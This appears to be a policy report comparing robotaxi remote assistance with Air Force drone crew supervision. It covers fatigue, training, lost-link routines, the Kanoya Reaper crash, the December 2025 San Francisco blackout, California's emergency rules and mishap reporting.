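The complaints about shifts are still credible, because crews changed shift every five to eight weeks. Health staff at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada told GAO that changing every three to four months would be better, since the body clock needs time to adjust. The Air Force itself had planned to rotate crews only every four to six months. People on the midnight shift also had to choose at weekends between keeping their sleep pattern and seeing their families.

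Rules on rest did not solve this. Crew members must report inadequate rest and may not fly once they do, but health officials at one base said crews often reported it inaccurately. Members of one focus group agreed, saying they did not want to leave their work to colleagues. Understaffing makes this worse. In September 2019, the Air Force had 20% fewer drone pilots and 28% fewer sensor operators than it had funded posts for. The Air Force warns in its own guidance that low crew ratios harm flight safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*.

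Combat adds its own stresses. One participant told GAO that a fighter pilot drops a bomb and leaves, while a Reaper crew may watch a person for hours, kill them and then examine the remains. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review, distinguishes crews who only watch from crews who also strike. Watching can cause exhaustion and a feeling of helplessness, and striking adds guilt and worry about harming bystanders. Preliminary evidence suggests that crews who strike have more burnout and moral distress, but perhaps no more diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder.

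Much of the strain had little to do with combat, however. *Facets of Occupational Burnout* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) studied Predator and Reaper crews. According to GAO's summary, the stressors participants named most often included long hours, too few staff, changing shifts, unattractive locations, poor facilities on base and badly designed workstations. An office that operates around the clock could have all of these problems.

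A related but less reliable figure supports the same conclusion. *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, a Chinese study from 2026, cites earlier research in which 46–48% of Reaper and Global Hawk pilots had severe symptoms such as anxiety, inattention or disturbed sleep. It describes both aircraft as armed, but the Global Hawk carries no weapons. If the figure is roughly right for pilots of both aircraft, killing can't be the main cause of their symptoms.

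### What the companies disclosed

Markey asked the seven companies how they train their remote staff and manage fatigue. The table summarises their letters to Markey.

| Company | Typical shift | Breaks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9 hours, including nights | Staff can log out when tired | A test for each type of request, repeated training every six months |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours in the seat | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Classroom, in-car and simulated cases, then a team lead's approval |
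| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of work, daytime only for most staff | 10 minutes per 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Simulation, then private roads, then public roads |
| Motional | Not given | Not given | About 60 days, including closed-course practice |
| Nuro | Not given | Not given | A structured programme, with no details |
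| Zoox | Not given | Regular, with no details | Follows California's rules, with more for new tools or areas |

Waymo described the most elaborate system. Applicants need a clean five-year driving record and must pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition, which are relevant to reading traffic lights and suggesting paths. Trainees practise on playbacks of real events and must pass a certification test for each type of request before answering live requests of that type. Everyone recertifies every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses the certificate at once and needs remedial training to regain it.

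Certifying assistants by request type is a good idea because it tests the work they will do. But it does not prevent every mistake. If Waymo's system worked as described, the assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin was certified for that type of question.

The policies in Tesla's letter also give operators mixed incentives to report fatigue. Operators may stop work if they report it, but drowsy driving leads to immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. An operator who is already drowsy might therefore say nothing, as some drone crews did. May Mobility calls its fatigue measures non-disciplinary, and Aurora bans retaliation against people who report fatigue. Operators are more likely to report fatigue honestly under these policies.

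Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest. The best available comparison comes from airline pilots. *Organizational Risk Factors for Aircrew Health*, a systematic review, cites a study by Goode that linked working days of about 10 to 12 hours to a 66% higher risk of accidents, and days of 13 hours or more to a 4.62 times greater risk. Remote assistants get tired in much the same way as pilots, but a truck that can pull over by itself makes their lapses less dangerous, so the percentages don't apply to them.

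Aurora's staff alternate between three and four working days a week, but the letter doesn't suggest that they keep switching between days and nights the way the drone crews do. Working nights for months at a time is hard, but probably easier than switching every few weeks.

### Assistants in the Philippines

Of the seven companies, only Waymo told Markey that it uses assistants abroad to help cars in the United States. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Interaksyon, describes opposition from both parties. Markey wanted assurance that remote staff would not endanger road users or national security. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines.

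Markey's safety objection is mainly that someone who has never held an American licence may not know the road rules where the car is driving. Waymo replies that its Philippine staff hold valid Philippine licences, have clean driving records, speak English at an upper-intermediate level or better, and are trained in those rules. Its team in the United States handles the most complex emergencies.

An American licence would be some help, since most American drivers learn early to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing. But it is weak evidence that someone can do the job, because a driving test mostly checks whether they can control a car, which assistants don't do. An assistant in Michigan may also be helping a car in Texas, and they and a colleague in Manila both depend on Waymo to teach them what is different about Texas.

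The assistant in the Austin case worked in Michigan, so being abroad did not cause that mistake, and working in the United States is not enough to prevent a serious error. But this one case doesn't show that assistants abroad are as accurate as those in the United States. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the United States, so a single mistake by one of them would be unsurprising even if staff abroad made somewhat more mistakes.

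Waymo could settle this by comparing how accurately its American and overseas staff answer the same types of question. If the American staff got 1 answer in 1,000 wrong and the overseas staff got 2, Waymo would have to grade about 23,500 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a lot of grading, but Waymo already checks samples of its assistants' work. Until it publishes the results by location, neither side has good evidence about accuracy.

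Staff abroad may also have a safety advantage that neither side seems to have mentioned. In winter, 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in California is 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. in the Philippines, so Waymo could cover the American night with people working in their own afternoon and evening. It hasn't said whether it schedules them this way, but the evidence from drone crews suggests it should.

Better training would not resolve the national security objection. Waymo says its assistants can use only company devices. It also says outside vendors help oversee the staff abroad. This arrangement could make it harder for American investigators to question someone after a crash.

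### What California requires

Zoox told Markey that its training for remote operators followed a California rule, so Axios was too sweeping when it reported shortly afterwards, in March 2026, that no regulations governed their qualifications. On 28 April, California adopted much more detailed requirements. Those in the table are from the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
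|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for the past three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Company certifies the person for each task | Company certifies the person for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe its risk assessment and precautions | No requirement |
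| Limit on hours | Heavy trucks only | None |

The rules are strictest for people who steer and brake. This makes sense for the licence and the driving record, but less sense for fatigue, since a tired operator who does neither can still misread a school bus. The limit on hours also has an odd gap, because ordinary taxi drivers may not drive for more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break, but remote robotaxi drivers have no such limit (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

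The same paper, which staff prepared for a hearing in June, says the DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts as valid. This fits the text, which doesn't say where the licence must come from and makes companies record the jurisdiction that issued it. So Waymo can keep using its assistants in the Philippines. Remote driving from abroad would be harder to arrange, because each remote driver must enrol in a state programme that alerts employers to changes in the driver's record. It is unclear how that would work for a record kept in Manila.

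### Regulating assistants like airline dispatchers

Cummings would go further and regulate these workers much like airline dispatchers. In 2017, she was already telling GE that fleets of cars would need "super-dispatchers" to supervise them remotely, with rapid reaction teams for mechanical problems.

Under Federal Aviation Administration rules, a dispatcher at a scheduled airline needs a personal certificate, which requires written and practical tests and usually a course of at least 200 hours. The dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for planning and releasing the flight. Dispatchers must also spend at least five hours a year observing flights from the cockpit, and airlines normally can't schedule them for more than 10 hours in a row.

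Waymo's assistants see each car only briefly, so giving them shared responsibility for the whole trip would mean blaming them for events they never saw. It would be fairer to hold them responsible only for their own answers.

A government certificate is easier to justify. It could cover what assistants at every company need to know, such as traffic law, emergency scenes and when to say they can't tell, and each company could test people on its own tools. Its main benefit would be independence, because a robotaxi company short of assistants could be tempted to cut its own course, as the Air Force did when it ran short of instructors. But a certificate would not have guaranteed the right answer in Austin, and a general exam would probably predict performance less well than Waymo's tests for specific requests.

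Observation rides would address the worry about local knowledge more directly than requiring an American licence would. An assistant could spend five hours a year riding in the cars in a city they support. This would be cheap for staff in Arizona but expensive for those in the Philippines, who might have to make do with recorded trips.

The limit on hours applies best to robotaxis because it doesn't depend on how similar the two jobs are. The shifts that Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility described already meet it, but Aurora's do not. Aurora could shorten its shifts without hiring many more people. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is four people at Aurora's average of 42 hours each, or 4.2 people at 40 hours. The burden would fall more on the staff, who would have to come in five days a week instead of three or four.

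## Planning for lost links, crashes and city-wide failures

Even well-trained, well-rested staff can't help a vehicle they can't reach. Losing the link is an emergency for a drone because it is still flying. Drones therefore have a lost-link routine, a set of instructions for flying alone until someone regains control. A robotaxi can usually pull over instead, which is simpler and often safer, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block a city's streets.

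### A drone's lost-link routine

The Reaper's uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and its downlink brings back video and flight data. The first four steps below come from U.S. Air Force investigators' description of what happens when the uplink fails, and the last two follow general practice.

1. **Detection.** Commands stop reaching the flight computer, and the ground station sounds an alarm.
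2. **Timer.** The computer waits for a set "arming time", so that it doesn't react to every brief interruption.
3. **Climb.** If the aircraft is low, it climbs to a preset altitude on a preset heading, usually in line with the runway.
4. **Preloaded route.** The aircraft then flies its emergency mission, a route already stored on board.
5. **Reconnection.** The crew try to restore the link, for example by changing antennas or switching consoles. A launch and recovery crew can act as a backup station once the aircraft is within range of their antenna.
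6. **Landing or ditching.** Whoever regains control lands the aircraft. If nobody does, it may be able to land itself. Otherwise it circles until its fuel runs out, so the route should end over empty land or water.

If the uplink returns at any point, the computer cancels the routine. A pilot who was flying by hand when the link failed gets control back immediately.

Air traffic controllers also need to know where a drone will go when it loses its link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a student project for the research organisation MITRE, points out that manufacturers and operators use different procedures, which makes the drone's path harder to predict. A common standard would help, though the route would still have to suit the terrain and weather.

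The routine doesn't always bring the aircraft home. In July 2011, a Predator over Afghanistan lost its downlink, and the U.S. Air Force presumed that it had crashed. Crews can also be wrong about whether the routine is running. In a 2016 Predator accident, one console locked up and the crew switched to the other. The link came back, but the downlink failed again about five seconds later. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, the crew thought they had lost the uplink as well as the downlink and that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. But the uplink was working, and the second console's throttle was at idle.

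A crew in that position can switch off its own transmitter to make sure the aircraft has lost its uplink and will start the routine. Doing this would probably have saved a Reaper at Kanoya Air Base in Japan.

### Thirty-three seconds at Kanoya

On 22 August 2023, the launch and recovery crew at Kanoya planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft approached too high and the pilot decided to land by hand. The touchdown was normal. The times below are in Greenwich time.

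| Time | Aircraft | Pilot's throttle |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | Touches down | Moves to idle |
| 02:02:14 | Loses its uplink and applies full power to take off again | Idle |
| 02:02:23 | Leaves the runway | Idle |
| 02:02:29 | Regains its uplink, and the engine drops to idle | Idle |
| 02:02:33 | Stalls | Idle |
| 02:02:40 | Is falling | Moves to full, with a steep pitch up |
| 02:02:44 | Hits the runway | Full |

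The aircraft, worth $21.5 million, was a total loss. The steep pitch up had made the stall worse.

The software reacted as its designers intended. When an aircraft is moving fast near the ground, the routine is meant to get it away from people and buildings so that it can try to reconnect. But this aircraft was already on the runway and slowing down, and the routine made it take off again. The uplink was missing for only 15 seconds, which would hardly have mattered in cruise, but it came back when the aircraft was just above the runway and needed full power.

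The investigators named two causes, the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to follow the go-around procedure. Standard practice was to push the throttle forward to match the software's setting or to switch off the ground antenna. A loud beep, a red warning and a sudden change to the infrared camera signalled that the link was lost. The crew saw the aircraft going around but did not realise that the lost-link routine was flying it. The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the MQ-9, and the cockpit recording shows that the pilot knew that disconnecting the antenna was an option.

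The crew made a mistake, but bumpless transfer would have kept the engine at full power until the pilot next moved the lever. An even safer design would leave the software in control after the link returns until the aircraft reaches a safe height or the pilot deliberately takes over. The pilot would still need a quick way to override the software in case it was the problem.

The base also had plenty of warning, because the crew had link problems every day of their deployment. Technicians had replaced an antenna cable on the aircraft ten days earlier, but the manufacturer's tests after the accident found that the replacement was damaged. The crew therefore had to use an antenna arrangement that was poor for landing, and the ground antenna had faults too. People had become used to working around a fault that needed fixing, as they had with the console freezes before the Nogales crash.

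### Pulling over, and when not to

A lost connection is a problem for a robotaxi mainly when the car needs help. If no help comes, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over. According to the California State Assembly, California requires companies to explain how their cars do this and how they would come to a controlled stop if the driving software failed.

The second requirement is harder to meet. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. This safety check probably caused the crash. Whatever stops the car after such a shutdown has to work without the failed software.

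Stopping can also expose passengers to danger from outside. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, relays the account of Sherman Watson, a passenger in San Francisco whose Waymo stood still while two vandals smashed its windscreen. For about ten minutes, he could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Waymo tells riders in a stopped car to stay seated with their seatbelts on, although they may leave if they choose. This is good advice for a breakdown on a busy road but doesn't help much during an attack.

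The most serious known failure came after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. In a recall notice the next month, Cruise told NHTSA that its software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was.

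Like the Reaper at Kanoya, the Cruise car carried out a usually sensible manoeuvre in a situation where it was dangerous. Pulling over gets a damaged car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car.

California's DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a driver, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service. A crash plan therefore also has to cover what the company tells investigators. Ideally, the company would give them the whole recording at once.

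The response to a Waymo collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 went better. A nine-year-old ran into the road between stopped cars near a school, and an empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child fell, then walked to the kerb, and the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The child had minor injuries.

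Stopping, calling for help and then moving is a good order of events. The incident wasn't a full test of Waymo's system, because the child was not trapped. Waymo has told Senator Markey that its cars pull over after a collision with or without a remote assistant's confirmation, so in some crashes the software alone may have to detect whether anyone is under the car. After hitting a person, a car should probably stay put until someone has confirmed that moving is safe. The main exceptions would be a fire or a stop on railway tracks.

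### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Two filings to the state's Public Utilities Commission make it possible to reconstruct in fair detail what happened to the robotaxis. Waymo (2026) gave its account on 30 January, and the city's emergency services replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

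| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Traffic lights begin to fail, and Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
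| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of incidents with robotaxis reach their peak |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistook these stops for separate cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases.

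Not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights. Waymo says some were ordinary waits in traffic, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been about one long stop for every 4.4 successful crossings. This supports Waymo's claim that its software could usually handle dark signals. It also shows that a fairly small share of cars making long stops can cause a lot of trouble when the roads are already crowded.

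City officials identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport, and one of the delayed vehicles lost 41 minutes. These are probably undercounts, because staff were too busy to write everything down.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged under three and a half minutes each. The calls occupied dispatchers while the city was receiving about 40% more 911 calls than usual. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly.

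Waymo's hotline had already been overloaded in an emergency before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to step in then too. Waymo called the combination of circumstances in the blackout novel, and the company had not faced a blackout of that size before.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had not paused its service sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco also reported Waymo's view that the utility had been too optimistic about restoring power. Both explanations are understandable, but Waymo could have stopped taking new bookings while it finished the rides in progress. By the time it suspended the service, the streets were so congested that the cars had trouble leaving.

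It is still unclear how long the cars blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first treated even the number of stops as confidential. Waymo released that number three weeks later, but at the March hearing it declined to tell supervisors how long the stops lasted.

### Why average demand is the wrong guide

A large pool of assistants can absorb requests that overlap by chance, but a shared cause such as a blackout makes staffing much harder.

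Suppose each of *N* cars has a probability *p* of requesting help in a given minute. The average number of requests is *Np*. If *r* is the correlation between any two cars (0 if their requests are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the variance is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is the typical distance from the average. The table uses an invented *p* of 1%.

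| Cars | Average requests per minute | Typical variation if unrelated | Typical variation if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 19 |
| 8,290 | 83 | 9.1 | 185 |

When requests are unrelated, a fleet ten times as large is easier to staff, because the variation falls from 35% of the average to 11%. If requests are even weakly correlated, the variation stays above twice the average no matter how large the fleet grows. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will see variation close to that in the third column, and may not see the variation in the fourth until a disaster.

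The blackout also disrupted much of what Waymo needed to recover. It cut power to Waymo's buildings, jammed the streets that its roadside workers needed, and tied up the hotline. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A common example is a flood that disables both a main generator and its backup because they are in the same basement. Stuck robotaxis also block one another. Stanford CIS noted that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

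A satellite failure can cut off many drones at once, but each drone then follows its own stored routine without waiting for a person. Waymo's cars had no time limit for confirmations at dark traffic signals, and according to Waymo's filing, they wait until an assistant responds. A car whose software was confident could instead treat the intersection as a four-way stop and proceed after a minute, while one that was unsure could turn off the road and park. This would be a bad rule for questions about a school bus, so the time limit would have to depend on the question.

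Waymo's fix was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It had introduced these requests when its fleet was small, and they worked during smaller outages. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This is probably more effective than hiring more assistants, but it only helps with dark signals.

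### Fireworks and floods

The next mass stoppage, which had a different cause, came on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered to watch fireworks over San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge and dozens of Waymos got stuck in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) adds that more than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

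Waymo blamed extreme congestion, which was certainly part of the problem. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, notes that more people came than expected, many by car. Uber, which competes with Waymo, wrote to the city that Waymo's cars had caused key obstructions. Human drivers were stuck too, but they can follow a police officer's shouted instructions without a phone signal.

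Many people in the area said they had lost phone service. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and that even with communications, a few dozen assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once. He was describing a general risk, and nobody seems to have established how many cars lost their connection that night. If many did, it was the closest thing yet to a fleet-wide lost link.

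Waymo's response to a flood on 18 November went better. The company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in an online incident registry. The entry lists one car blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled elsewhere. Withdrawing cars early seems to have worked, but Waymo had a forecast, which it wouldn't have for a substation fire.

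### California's emergency rules

California had passed a law on robotaxis in emergencies, AB 1777, in 2024, and the DMV wrote it into the regulations it adopted in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the main duties:

- **Calls.** Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, on a dedicated phone line and through a voice link in the car. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the car.
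- **Emergency zones.** Officials can send an electronic message that closes an area to robotaxis. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave, and no others may enter.
- **Manual control.** First responders must have access to a system for overriding and moving the car themselves.

These rules address several of the failures in December. A 53-minute call would now clearly violate them. Under them, the fire crew blocked on Grant Avenue might also have got through, because the city had already sent two messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

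The rules cover the ambulance less well. A stopped car delayed it on its way to a call, and a zone around the scene of an emergency doesn't clear every street leading there. The 30-second limit also applies only to answering the phone, not to moving the car. A company could meet it by taking assistants away from stranded cars to answer calls, leaving nobody free to do what the callers request.

The two-minute limit has a similar weakness, because it applies only to the company's instruction. A car in gridlock can receive the instruction immediately and still be unable to leave. Closing a third of San Francisco would have sent hundreds of cars towards the same few exits. It might be better to tell some of them to park where they are, if they leave room for a fire engine.

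The larger omission is planning. San Francisco's emergency services asked the state to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies and test the plans in joint exercises. They also wanted data on where cars stop and for how long, which the new immobilization reports partly provide. In July, after the fireworks, Lurie was still calling for companies to prove that they could cope with extraordinary conditions before deploying. A company can't guarantee this, but it could at least show how many cars it can clear from a district in an hour with half its connections down.

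Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law, but the notice has no set penalty. The DMV's new power to restrict a fleet without banning it is more useful. In 2023, before it had that power, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. It has since restricted Waymo, barring it from California's freeways from 11 November 2026 and calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

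One reason for the ban was that three Waymos had entered the same construction closure. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the incident to 5 November. Waymo stressed that there were no injuries or collisions. But cars running the same software will probably make the same mistake in the same place, which three human drivers would be less likely to do. Shared software is therefore a common cause of failure, even when the power and phone networks are working.

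### Jamming, spoofing and attacks on a fleet

An attacker can cause such failures deliberately. Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, such as a fake satellite navigation signal that makes a vehicle miscalculate its position.

A lost-link routine protects reasonably well against jamming of the control link, because it was designed for a drone that receives no commands. It works less well if the attacker also interferes with navigation, since the drone must know its position to follow its stored route. In a 2012 demonstration, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to lead a small helicopter drone astray. The U.S. Air Force has since added contested and degraded operations to its manual for evaluating MQ-9 crews.

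A jammer beside a road is less of a threat to robotaxis because it reaches only nearby cars, which can still use their cameras and stored maps to drive or stop. People can also immobilise robotaxis without a radio, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets.

The greater risk lies in the central systems that send software updates, trips and advice to every car. An attacker who got into them could repeat the December gridlock just by stopping a few hundred cars at rush hour, and might also lock the company's staff out of the tools they would use to clear it. California has required robotaxis to meet industry standards on cyber-attacks since 2018. Such standards make a break-in less likely, but a company also needs a way to move its cars if one happens.

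Some of the new emergency powers add to this risk. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, and a message from officials can clear robotaxis from a neighbourhood, so a forged message could too. Checking each message by telephone would use up much of the two minutes, so officials' messages should carry a digital signature that a computer can verify almost instantly. Companies could also limit how many cars a single staff account can stop, and require a second person's approval to stop more.

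## Checking whether the supervision works

When an accident destroys a US Air Force drone, the service normally has to publish a report on the cause. It also publishes yearly accident rates. Robotaxi companies record almost everything their remote staff do but publish very little about them. The Air Force's system is worth studying, but it measures accidents much better than it measures supervision.

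### Two investigations of one crash

The U.S. Air Force calls accidents mishaps and sorts them by severity into classes A to E. Under its *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), a mishap is Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or does at least $2 million in damage. The damage threshold is now $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

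A Class A mishap usually leads to two investigations. The safety investigation comes first, and its only purpose is to prevent another accident. Its witness statements, findings and recommendations are privileged, and investigators can promise some witnesses confidentiality. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) prohibits commanders from using a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation.

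The accident investigation is a legal inquiry. It begins with the facts that safety investigators can share, produces a public report, and preserves evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action. Accident board members who see privileged material about the crash normally have to leave.

This separation matters because a pilot who skipped a checklist step has little reason to admit it to someone collecting evidence for a disciplinary case. The disadvantage is that the public gets only the legal version, which shows that the crew at Kanoya did not follow the go-around procedure but not what the safety investigators recommended.

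The public reports are also slow. Air Combat Command took almost a year to announce the findings on the Reaper lost on 31 August 2025 (*MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released*, 2026). The reports can still be very informative. In December 2024, a Reaper lost its propeller and fell into the Mediterranean. The manufacturer suspected a retaining ring, which according to the accident report had a "history of excessive wear and failure". Technicians would have replaced the ring at 3,000 flight hours, but the aircraft had flown only about half that (*A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea*, 2025). Nobody could prove the cause without the wreck, but an outsider who reads this can reasonably ask whether 3,000 hours is too long.

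### From 32 crashes to about three

Predators crashed about 32 times per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-2000s, according to the study that Flight International described. For all Air Force drones, the Class A rate was 3.58 in the 2016 fiscal year and 2.91 in 2023, according to Air Force Times (2024). The 2023 rate is about 91% lower than the Predator rate, but the Predator figure covers a single type of aircraft and used a lower cost threshold. The rate for crewed aircraft in 2023 was 1.18, so drones still had about two and a half times as many serious accidents per hour.

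The closest thing to a recent MQ-9 figure is a yearly count for all of the service's drones.

| Year | Class A drone mishaps |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019, 2020 and 2021 | 6 each year |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 9 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025, to mid-August | 3 |

These numbers are too small to conclude much about any one year. If the true risk was the same in 2022 and 2023 and the drones flew equally often, thirteen mishaps would still split at least as unevenly as 4 and 9 about 27% of the time.

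Preliminary figures through late May 2026 showed the lowest Class A mishap rate of the decade for Air Force aircraft, crewed and uncrewed combined.

The Air Force excludes combat losses, which have been heavy, from these rates. In 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers, worth $200 million, within weeks. By late May 2026, the service had lost 14 aircraft of all kinds that year, a total that Air & Space Forces Magazine connects with the war in Iran. The magazine's *Air Force Chief* notes that Iranian air defences have at times threatened the slow-flying Reaper. Counting these losses separately makes sense, because a missile hit is not evidence of whether a throttle was badly designed.

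Another exemption is easier to question. If a commander knowingly sends a drone into conditions where the mission is worth the risk of losing it, and those conditions destroy it, the Department of the Air Force does not treat the loss as a reportable mishap. The safety office only emails a short account to the chief of safety. A Reaper lost to icing on an urgent mission might therefore never appear in the mishap rate.

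### What a mishap rate misses

The mishap rate includes both equipment failures, such as a lost propeller, and crew errors, such as a pilot shutting down the engine by mistake, so its long decline doesn't show that crews got better at supervising. More reliable engines and automatic landing probably explain much of the decline. Longer missions would also lower the rate per hour without making any landing safer, because a 19-hour flight has only one landing.

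The rate also leaves out near misses. The public learned of the daily link problems at Kanoya only because a Reaper crashed. If the crew had pushed the throttle forward in time, the flight would have counted as a success.

The Air Force does collect some of this information internally. Staff must report hazards they notice, and safety offices can study several similar events together. Its Line Operations Safety Audit also gathers data on human factors and working conditions during everyday flights. The audit is probably the most useful model for robotaxis because it examines days when nothing goes wrong, while an accident report can describe one bad handover in detail but can't show how many handovers went well.

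Outsiders can use even an imperfect rate as evidence. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren released figures showing that the military's Class A mishap rate had generally risen since 2020. In January 2026, the Pentagon set up a task force in response to a six-year high in mishaps in 2024. Markey had no comparable figures for robotaxi remote assistance.

### Why seven companies gave no rate

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles start a session with remote staff, per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions change the vehicle's plan. None gave either number. The table lists the reasons from their reply letters.

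| Company | Reason for giving no figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Trade secret; the raw count is "not material" to judging the software |
| Tesla | Left out the question, with a general statement about trade secrets |
| Aurora | The frequency varies; operating details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | Confidential; the rate keeps changing, and companies' figures aren't comparable |
| Nuro | Security, privacy and confidentiality |
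| Motional | None |
| Zoox | None |

The trade-secrecy argument has some merit, because a rival who knew Waymo's request rate could estimate how many staff Waymo needs per car and how quickly that number is falling. This justifies keeping the figure from the public, but a regulator could still see it. Waymo objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public without legal protection, and Interiano offered Markey's office a private briefing on Aurora's operations. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence each month and publish them a year later, when they would be much less useful to competitors.

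May Mobility is right that the figures aren't comparable today. One company might count every request, while another counts only those that a person answers. At Waymo the two counts would differ greatly, because its cars resolve most requests themselves. A shared definition would fix this, as the mishap classes do for the armed forces. Even without one, readers could compare each company's figures with its own from the year before.

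Waymo's claim that the count is "not material" is harder to accept, because in the same answer the company credits better software with a large fall in requests per mile. If a falling rate is a sign of progress, the rate must be at least somewhat informative.

A robotaxi that often uses remote help may simply be careful. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey therefore infers too much when it argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Markey (2026), in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, accepts that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

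### Why requests per mile can mislead

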